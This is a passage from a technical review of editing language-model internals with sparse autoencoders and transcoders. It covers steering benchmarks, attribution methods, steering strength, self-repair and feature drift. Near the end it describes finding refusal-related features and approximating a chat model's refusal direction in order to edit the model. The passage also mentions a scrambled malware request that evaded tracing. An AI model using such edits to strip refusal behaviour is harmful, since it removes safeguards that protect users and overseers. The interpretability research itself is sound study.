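and subtract the value without the edit.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it does nothing recognisable at medium strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with this feature at the right strength makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

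In a random sample of 100 features per layer, few features scored highly on both measures. Features in the first half of the model tended to be input features, features in the last third tended to be output features, and those in between scored low on both measures. Features with output scores above 0.9 made the model write about twice as many of their listed tokens as the average feature did. Part of this difference arises because the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens.

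*AxBench* provides a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improves SAE steering two- to threefold, which brings it close to supervised methods. However, they measure this improvement against the scores Wu and colleagues published. When Arad and colleagues reran the method without the filter, it already scored higher than the published results, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

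| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter raised the score to 1.9 times the rerun's score at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filtered average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, whereas the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting include all 500 concepts. The results show that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but not that an SAE has a good steering feature for any given concept.

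Jørgensen and Hansen come to a similar conclusion in their reply to *AxBench*. They match SAE features to the tags that users gave to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They remove features with low output scores and choose a steering strength for each remaining feature. These features steer almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. The test is easier than one that starts from a fixed list of concepts, because it only includes concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature.

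Steering with several features still requires choosing them well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranks features by several existing scores and steers with the top k together. Success did not keep rising with k under any of the scores. Replacing half of the top k with random features from slightly lower in the ranking sometimes worked better.

### Swapping one variable

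Steering a model towards a topic, such as baseball, is a loose test because many different changes could make the model mention it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that represents one variable in a computation.

In the sum 17+25, the variable is whether to carry a one. The researcher runs the model on 30+47, which needs no carry, and then on 17+25, with only the features thought to represent the carry set to their values from the first run. If they are the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. This is a form of activation patching, so it involves no steering strength.

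Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of what to copy: the entire activation vector, single coordinates (which they call neurons), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), SAE features, and directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). For coordinates, principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask that selects which ones to copy. DAS learns new directions by carrying out swaps and adjusting the directions until the answers match the predictions. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers.

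| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Entire vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Gemma-2 2B | 79% | 56% | 55% | 48% | 43% |
| The same | Llama-3.1 8B | 78% | 57% | 65% | 56% | 49% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 75% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 52% | 52% | 47% | 41% | 35% |

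DAS did best overall, and SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates. No method did well on the carry, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance.

Arad and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, later improved SAE steering on *AxBench* by choosing features better. These gains do not overturn the *MIB* result, because Mueller and colleagues had already trained their choice of features on the swaps. Poor labels therefore can't explain the low SAE scores. The dictionaries seem to lack compact groups of features for variables like these, even though they contain features that can introduce a topic. The success of DAS also calls for some caution, because training a direction on swaps can produce one that activates a pathway the model does not normally use.

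### Which scores predict the effect of an edit

Researchers often choose features by a score computed from ordinary runs, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the behaviour of interest. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether such scores predict the effect of editing the feature in the original model.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. They selected 39 features for this task using FDFI, a statistical measure of importance. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example by a rule that required their method to do better, so it is an illustration and not evidence for the method.

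Their method uses the gradient. For an edit that adds Δ(h) to each activation, they define its attribution as

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where F is the log-probability of the correct answer. One backward pass through the original model, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for a prompt.

They compared α with the slope β of a linear probe, the best-fitting line for estimating F from the activation's position along the feature's decoder direction at the last token. The probe predicts that moving the activation one unit along this direction will change F by β.

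They prove that runs without edits generally can't determine an edit's effect. Suppose every prompt in a dataset gives an activation (h₁, h₂) of the form (t, 0). Then F = h₁ and F = h₁ + 5h₂ fit the data equally well, but adding (0, 1) to the activation has no effect under the first and an effect of 5 under the second. In their data, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the activations in such a group can vary in at most ten directions.

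They also show that the gap between the probe's prediction and the attribution is always the sum of three terms:

- **Curvature.** The probe fits one straight line across prompts, but the model's response to a small change may be much steeper or flatter than that line.
- **Omitted variables.** Other parts of the activation change along with the feature on ordinary prompts, and the probe attributes their effects to the feature. In the example with h = (X, X), this term is the entire gap.
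- **Uneven edits.** Ablation changes some prompts more than others. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on half of the prompts, where the output ignores it, and 0 on the other half, where the output would be sensitive to it. Ablating it then has no effect on any prompt, although its average activation and the average sensitivity are both well above zero.

The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, naming antonyms and adding numbers. For the features that FDFI selected, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient, depending on the model.

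Guo and colleagues then selected the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered with them in very small steps. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects. Gradient attribution had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and its typical size was within 0.1% of the real effect. This match is mostly a check on the calculation, because a gradient has to be accurate for a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

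Ablations are a harder test because they are full-sized edits. Guo and colleagues ablated the FDFI-selected features one at a time and compared the change in F with both predictions, this time using the gradient on each prompt. F is measured in standard deviations within each task.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
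| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with real effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with real effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe predicts the correct sign less than half the time because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is never active there. Probes that average over all prompt tokens mostly avoid this problem, but they still overestimate the effects of ablation and often get the sign wrong. The gradient predicts the sign of an effect more reliably than its size, as its correlations of about 0.6 on the two Gemma models also show.

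Finally, they used each score to choose up to ten features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in average activation between high and low values of F in 24 combinations, and than FDFI's sets in 23, although the lead over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. On Gemma-2-9B, the average effect was 2.165 for the attribution sets and 0.028 for the probe-coefficient sets.

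The attribution sets had larger effects partly because the coefficient sets contain rarely active features, and ablating those changes little. The attribution sets still had larger effects than the correlation, rank-test and coefficient sets after Guo and colleagues divided by the size of the edit. But Guo and colleagues chose the attribution sets to maximise the size of the effect, and a large effect is not enough for someone who wants to change one behaviour without harming others.

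Attribution also becomes unreliable for large steering steps, and the effects predicted for single features may not sum to the effect of changing them together. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradient predicted that ablating the ten features from the attribution set would make "Italian" more likely, but ablating them made it less likely.

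## How the strength of an edit changes the result

A surrogate's prediction is most reliable for small edits. Let F(h) be an output of the original model, and suppose a researcher adds αv to the activation h. For small α,

F(h + αv) = F(h) + α(v · ∇F) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. This is a Taylor expansion. A gradient gives the term in α and leaves out the rest, and an attribution graph makes the same kind of straight-line prediction. Doubling α doubles the predicted effect but makes the first omitted term four times as large. Guo and colleagues' gradient attribution, which was almost exact for very small steering steps, failed for steps five times as large.

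Normalisation limits the effect of larger edits. Suppose the activation is (0, 10), the edit adds α(1, 0), and the model then rescales the result to length 1.

| α | Straight-line prediction for the first coordinate | Actual first coordinate | Actual second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The effect first grows linearly and then levels off, by which point little of the original activation is left. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that the same happens in a transformer if the researcher steers every token position. As the steering strength α grows, the logits approach those the model would compute from the normalised steering vector alone, so they depend less and less on the prompt. Well before this limit, the edit switches neurons on or off, which changes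 how steeply the output responds to further increases in α.

### Features that enter or leave the active set

Some dictionaries have thresholds that even a small edit can cross. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest positive scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and two features score 1.00 and 0.95, so their activations are (1.00, 0). An edit in an earlier layer lowers the first score by 0.10. An attribution graph keeps the same feature active, so it predicts (0.90, 0). But the second feature now has the higher score, so the activations are actually (0, 0.95).

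Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often editing a feature in one layer changes which features are active in the next. The experiments used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers. Each SAE keeps 16 or 32 features active at a time. Removing one feature in the earlier layer changed the set of active features in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Weakening the feature by 10% changed the set in only 19% to 25% of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

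Li therefore proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or inactive, and then selects the top k again. Li measures each graph's relative error, which is the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the true change in activations. Predicting no change gives a relative error of 1, and the ordinary graph does hardly better in the example above, at 0.95. On one Pythia-70M pair, selecting the top k again cut the median relative error for removing a feature from 0.739 to 0.121.

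The ordinary graph had a low error for small edits, such as 0.017 for weakening a feature by 10%. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, its error was also low for removing a feature (0.075), because a ReLU feature's activation rises gradually from zero. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until its score passes a threshold, so their features can jump too, but Li did not measure such a dictionary.

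Surprisingly, the margin graph predicted the model's output less well than the ordinary graph. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error in the predicted change was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237.

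The reason is the reconstruction error. In the example with two features, let their encoder and decoder vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the original activation be (1.00, 0.95). The SAE rebuilds (1.00, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.95). The edit moves the activation to (0.90, 0.95). The SAE now rebuilds (0, 0.95), which leaves an error of (0.90, 0). Li's test decodes the predicted activations but adds the error from *before* the edit:

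Ordinary graph: (0.90, 0) + (0, 0.95) = (0.90, 0.95)

Margin graph: (0, 0.95) + (0, 0.95) = (0, 1.90)

The ordinary graph produces exactly the right activation despite predicting the wrong features, while the margin graph predicts the right features but gives the wrong activation when they are combined with the old reconstruction error. The original model's activation changed only slightly, but the SAE's description of it changed a lot. In Li's data, the decoded change from features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

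The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs on a very small model, but the arithmetic applies to any TopK SAE. To predict which features will switch on, it is best to repeat the TopK selection after the edit. To predict the output, it is safer to pass the change forward as an activation vector than to decode it from features along the way. When Li predicted feature activations two layers later, the error was 0.053 with the activation vector and at least 0.884 with decoding at the layer in between. A large change in feature activations after an edit is therefore weak evidence of a large change in the original model.

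### Units of strength

Researchers measure steering strength in several units, and the same edit can look weak in one and strong in another. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1, an activation of 2 on the current prompt, and a maximum activation of 5 over a large sample of text. Suppose also that the whole activation vector has length 20. If a researcher adds 10 times the decoder vector, the strength is 10 in raw units, 5 times the feature's current activation, twice its maximum, or half the length of the activation vector.

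Raw coefficients are hard to compare because they depend on the length of the steering vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, probe vectors needed coefficients about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did to have a similar effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe coefficients were less than a twentieth of those on the other two models. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also warns against comparing coefficients between SAEs, which may normalise activations differently.

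Edit strengths expressed as multiples of a feature's maximum activation don't carry over reliably between models either. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could make Claude 3 Sonnet keep talking about the bridge. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce this using Llama 3.1 8B and a feature for the Eiffel Tower with a maximum activation of 4.77. Anthropic had reported strengths of 5 to 10 times the maximum, which would be about 24 to 48 here, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish. The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vector. Measuring strength relative to that length accounts for the layer's scale, but not for how sensitive later layers are to a particular direction.

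Defining the unit of strength by the model's behaviour avoids that problem. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. For each feature, they found the threshold strength at which a judge model gave the answers an average of 30 points out of 100. They then varied the strength in steps measured in standard deviations of these thresholds across features.

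Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off an off-topic answer and starts again. It did this in 7.4% of answers when the edit strength was set separately for each feature. When every feature had the same strength, it did so in at most 2.7%, because a shared strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

### Dose-response curves

Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers using three models, 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. As strength increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell.

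The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Edits for formatting concepts, such as using emojis, succeeded about half as often as edits for concepts about the content or style of an answer. Averaged over all strengths, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages are a poor guide to the best achievable result because they include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high.

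The same feature can need different strengths for different prompts. At a coefficient of 8, Louapre's model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the model was asked for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, but at 11 it mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain part of the inverted U with a simplified model in which every token's logit changes in a straight line with α. If token z's logit rises by m(z) per unit of strength, its probability p(z) changes at the rate

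p(z) × (m(z) − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As steering makes the fastest-rising tokens more likely, m̄ increases. A token's probability starts to fall once m̄ passes its own m(z). Suppose a researcher steers towards sadness, and m is 0 for "the", 1 for "sad" and 2 for "despair".

| α | "the" | "sad" | "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
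| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

As the edit gets stronger, "sad" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though its logit keeps rising. At high strengths, a few tokens have almost all the probability, which helps explain why strongly steered models repeat themselves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on real language models.

Their simplified model also predicts that the combined probability of all the concept's tokens keeps rising, in an S-shape. When they asked a judge model whether steered answers contained the concept, the curves were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation displaced words. Fan and colleagues' success rate falls at high strengths because they also require a coherent answer. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which used coefficients from 1 to 20, reports that expression of the trait itself rises and then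 falls, probably because incoherent text no longer expresses the trait. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

In these experiments, answers generally got worse as steering became stronger. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended type but made them less fluent. Fluency began to fall at lower strengths for two of the types.

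Steering can also damage the model's general ability to predict text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this on a million tokens of web text using cross-entropy, a loss that rises when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. For small α, their theory predicts

increase in loss ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of m over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α because the theory assumes that the unsteered model already predicts as well as possible. In every language model they tested, the loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at high strengths. Near zero, halving the strength should therefore roughly halve the intended effect but cut the damage to about a quarter.

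### Why removing a feature often does too little

Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse features instead of just removing them, and they describe their choice of steering strengths as somewhat ad hoc. Multiplying a feature's activation a by a factor M changes it by (M − 1)a. Removal (M = 0) subtracts a, a factor of −1 subtracts 2a, and a factor of −5 subtracts 6a, so an edit at −5 is three times as large as one at −1.

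The factor needed gives a rough idea of how much an edit misses. Suppose that an edit reaches only a share s of the mechanism it targets, and that the model responds in a straight line. Cancelling the whole mechanism then requires

(1 − M) × s = 1, or M = 1 − 1/s

A share of 80% needs a factor of −0.25, a half needs −1, and a sixth needs −5.

A share may be low because the group of features is incomplete. This could explain a result in the acronym experiment, where the group for an A in second place had a clear effect on "DAG" only at −5. That group had one feature, while the group for D had six. If the features are similar, steering one at −5 changes the activation as much as removing six, so the result would be expected if the A group is missing most of its features. Another reason for the weak effect, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that the A group acts on the answer indirectly,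 through the group for "DA".

Adding similar-looking features to a group doesn't necessarily fix this. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two CLT features that respond to the word "green", promote similar tokens, and are active when the model answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect on it. The second feature connects mainly to later features for numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer when the question asked for green's numerical code.

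In one test, a language model had to pick out the only feature that affected the answer from each of ten groups of lookalike features. The right feature's average rank, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, was 0.446 when the model was given the texts that activate each feature and the tokens each promotes. It improved to 0.355 when the model was also given the later features that each one connects to. Louapre steered with several Eiffel Tower features at once and found only a marginal benefit over one well-chosen feature.

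The edit may also leave out some of the layers a feature writes to. If a CLT feature writes equally to ten layers and constrained patching covers four of them, the share is 0.4 and the factor needed is −1.5. This can't explain why SAE steering needs such high strengths, because an SAE feature writes to only one place. Louapre's coefficient of 8, for example, was 1.7 times the feature's maximum activation. Making a model bring up an unrelated topic may require more strength than removing a step from a computation.

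Reconstruction error is probably too small to be the main reason edits need large negative factors in most cases. If the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku missed 21.7% of a mechanism, in line with its average error, a factor of −0.28 would be enough to cancel the whole mechanism. The CLT can capture a much smaller share on particular prompts, such as the scrambled request for malware, where most of the relevant computation was in the error nodes. Moderate losses can also combine. If a group contains half the relevant features and the edit covers half of what they write, the edit reaches a quarter of the mechanism and needs a factor of −3.

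### Self-repair by later layers

Later layers can also make up for part of what an edit removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a language model and found that other layers compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured this for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds straight to the correct token's logit, without passing through later layers. They define

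self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the share in the formula above is 0.4. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it was larger than the effect removed, so the ablation improved the prediction.

Normalisation causes some of this without any later component responding. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then for a head in the last layer

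change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Ablating a head often makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so S/S′ is above 1 and normalisation amplifies what remains. With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, rather than −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is ablated.

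In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the values of these core neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

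On this scale, common ablations have very different strengths. If a neuron's values on the two statements are 6 and 2, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well beyond the value for the opposite answer. If the values are 3 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of only −0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components, mostly neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

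contribution = b + γλ

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. For example, if b is 0 and γ is −1, the component lowers the preference for the correct verdict by 1 in the intact model. Reducing λ to 0 removes this effect, so the preference rises by 1. This looks like a repair, although the component is still following the same rule. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The response levelled off when λ went below −1.

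In these experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The difference from Rushing and Nanda's 30% may come from the type of edit. Replacing a head's output with one from an unrelated text tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matching statement doesn't necessarily do so.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair reduces the effect of an edit by a roughly constant proportion within the normal range of activations. For example, if an edit removes 1 unit and later components restore 0.6, the net effect is 0.4, and an edit twice as large has a net effect of 0.8. This would help explain why stronger edits succeed where removal has little effect. Their evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a smaller test on GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same proportional pattern.

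Self-repair probably explains less of the overcompensation in circuit tracing. Constrained patching lets later MLPs compensate only after the patched range ends, and frozen attention patterns prevent heads from compensating by attending elsewhere.

A model can also compensate for an edit later in the text, while the edit is still active. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, using phrases such as "wait, that's not right". It did not restart in any of 7,892 unsteered responses. Restarts were most common just below the threshold strength, and at higher strengths the output became repetitive.

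The model seems to react mostly to the off-topic text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off-topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The text doesn't explain everything, though, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a restart than when they supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length. The measured effect of a steering edit can therefore depend on how much of the response a researcher scores.

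## When the encoder receives inputs unlike its training data

An encoder learns to read features from one model's activations on one body of data, but researchers often apply it to other activations. The input may be of a new kind, such as scrambled text. The original model may have changed, usually through fine-tuning. Or the encoder may be part of a replacement model, where it reads activations that earlier transcoders have distorted.

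A small SAE shows how a wrong reading becomes a wrong edit. Suppose every activation in the training data has the form h = (s + n, n), where s is a concept and n is something unrelated. The SAE has two features:

a₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which writes along (1, 0)

a₂ = ReLU(h₂), which writes along (1, 1)

On the training data, a₁ = s, a₂ = n, and the reconstruction is perfect. New inputs can break this in two ways:

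- **False reading.** The concept is absent, but some new content produces the activation (4, 2). The SAE reads a₁ = 2. Ablating the feature gives (2, 2), which removes part of the new content.
- **Missed reading.** New content writes (0, 4) and the concept adds (2, 0), so the activation is (2, 4). The SAE reads a₁ = 0, and ablating the feature changes nothing although the concept is present.

Steering with a fixed multiple of the decoder vector avoids both errors, because the size of the edit doesn't depend on a₁. A wrong reading can still lead the researcher to steer with the wrong feature.

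The usual measure of how badly a dictionary fits an activation is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always predicting μ, and anything above 1 is worse than that. Let μ be (3, 2) in the example. For the missed reading, the SAE rebuilds (2, 4) as (4, 4), so the FVU is 4/5 = 0.8. For the false reading, it rebuilds (4, 2) exactly, so the FVU is 0 even though the edit is wrong.

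### New kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this early on with surrogates simpler than sparse dictionaries. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the query and key vectors in the second attention layer by keeping only the directions along which the vectors varied most.

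With four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone studying only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Another simplification, which let the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, would have led to an overestimate, because it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than 10 deep.

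Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but more deeply nested Java did not show this increase. The effect was largest for a head that seems to copy earlier words. With that head simplified, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's in 75% of cases on Java and in as few as 61% on an unseen language.

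They suggest that the data used to fit the simplification may lack the new patterns, or that the directions needed for generalisation may vary too little for the simplification to keep them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) supports the second explanation with a network that computes one easy and one hard property of its input. The network identified the easy property perfectly with only the two strongest directions kept, but it was at chance on the hard one until at least four were kept. FVU is a poor guide to this kind of loss, because omitting a property that accounts for 2% of the variance raises a dictionary's FVU by only 0.02.

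When an SAE fails on unfamiliar inputs, the fault can lie in the decoder rather than the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of known features. It kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best feature activations on each input, and the results did not meaningfully improve. The main problem was that the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions. An edit along such a vector would be wrong even if the feature activations were read perfectly.

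Sometimes the dictionary fails so badly that there is little to edit. In the scrambled request for password-stealing malware mentioned earlier, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer begins, but could not trace what had activated them. They consider this unsurprising because the prompt is so unlike typical text. A researcher could still edit those late features, but could not use the graph to find the step at which the model detected that the request was harmful.

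When the dictionary does find features on unfamiliar inputs, editing them can do harm. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied this in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. Their method takes CLIP's final activation x for an image, amplifies all the active SAE features, and adds the decoded difference to x. Before a final rescaling, the result is

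x + α(x − b) + α(x̂ − x)

where α is the steering strength, b is the decoder's constant, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Since b is close to the average activation, the second term emphasises what distinguishes this image from the average one. The third term is reconstruction error, which goes straight into the edit. Its length is about √FVU times that of the second term. At an FVU of 0.21, the error is 0.46 times as long as the useful part of the edit, and at 1.93 it is 1.39 times as long.

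They trained one shared SAE on three image datasets and used it on those three and six others. They also tested a gate that skips the edit when an image's FVU is above a threshold. The strictest threshold was the 90th percentile of FVU among training images from two of the datasets. The table gives classification accuracy on six of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | No edit | SAE trained on this dataset | Shared SAE, no gate | Shared SAE, strictest gate | Share of images edited with the gate |
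|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.07% | 64.52% | 64.63% | 64.27% | 99.93% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76% | 52.69% | 48.81% | 51.76% | 0% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 27.69% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 54.80% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.11% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53% | 80.95% | 79.72% | 78.44% | 2.30% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 34.65% | 30.76% | 30.39% | 54.20% |

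On Aircraft, the same kind of edit helped with an SAE trained on aircraft but hurt with the shared SAE, so the mismatch between the shared SAE and its inputs explains the harm. The gate prevented this harm by almost never editing. The shared SAE fit CUB-200 badly, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 1.93, even though CUB-200 was one of its three training datasets.

The gate was also sometimes wrong. On Caltech101, it blocked nearly all the edits, although editing every image would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, a lower FVU did not mean a safer edit, and the gate made the result worse. Editing the images that passed the gate lowered accuracy by 1.22 points, and editing the blocked images as well would have recovered 0.37 points.

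### A changed original model

Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one trained on the base model, which has only learned to predict text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and their chat versions. Moving from ordinary text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the new kind of input rather than the changes to the model.

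Other tests of reconstruction have gone well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, work almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the original model's SAE reconstructed the activations of fine-tuned models with at most 25% of the variance unexplained. But the fine-tuning methods in that test were designed to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

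Even when reconstruction is good, different features may be active. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat models had clearly different activations, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.33 means that the two models share 50 of them. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and does not need to create new ones. Some of the difference may come from the SAEs, because in a TopK SAE even a small change in an activation can replace some of the active features.

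Their experiment on refusal shows how drift affects edits. They used the same base-trained SAE to find features that are more active on harmful than on harmless instructions, once with activations from the base model Gemma-2-2B and once with activations from its chat version. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. They then combined the decoder vectors of the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and edited the chat model with each approximation.

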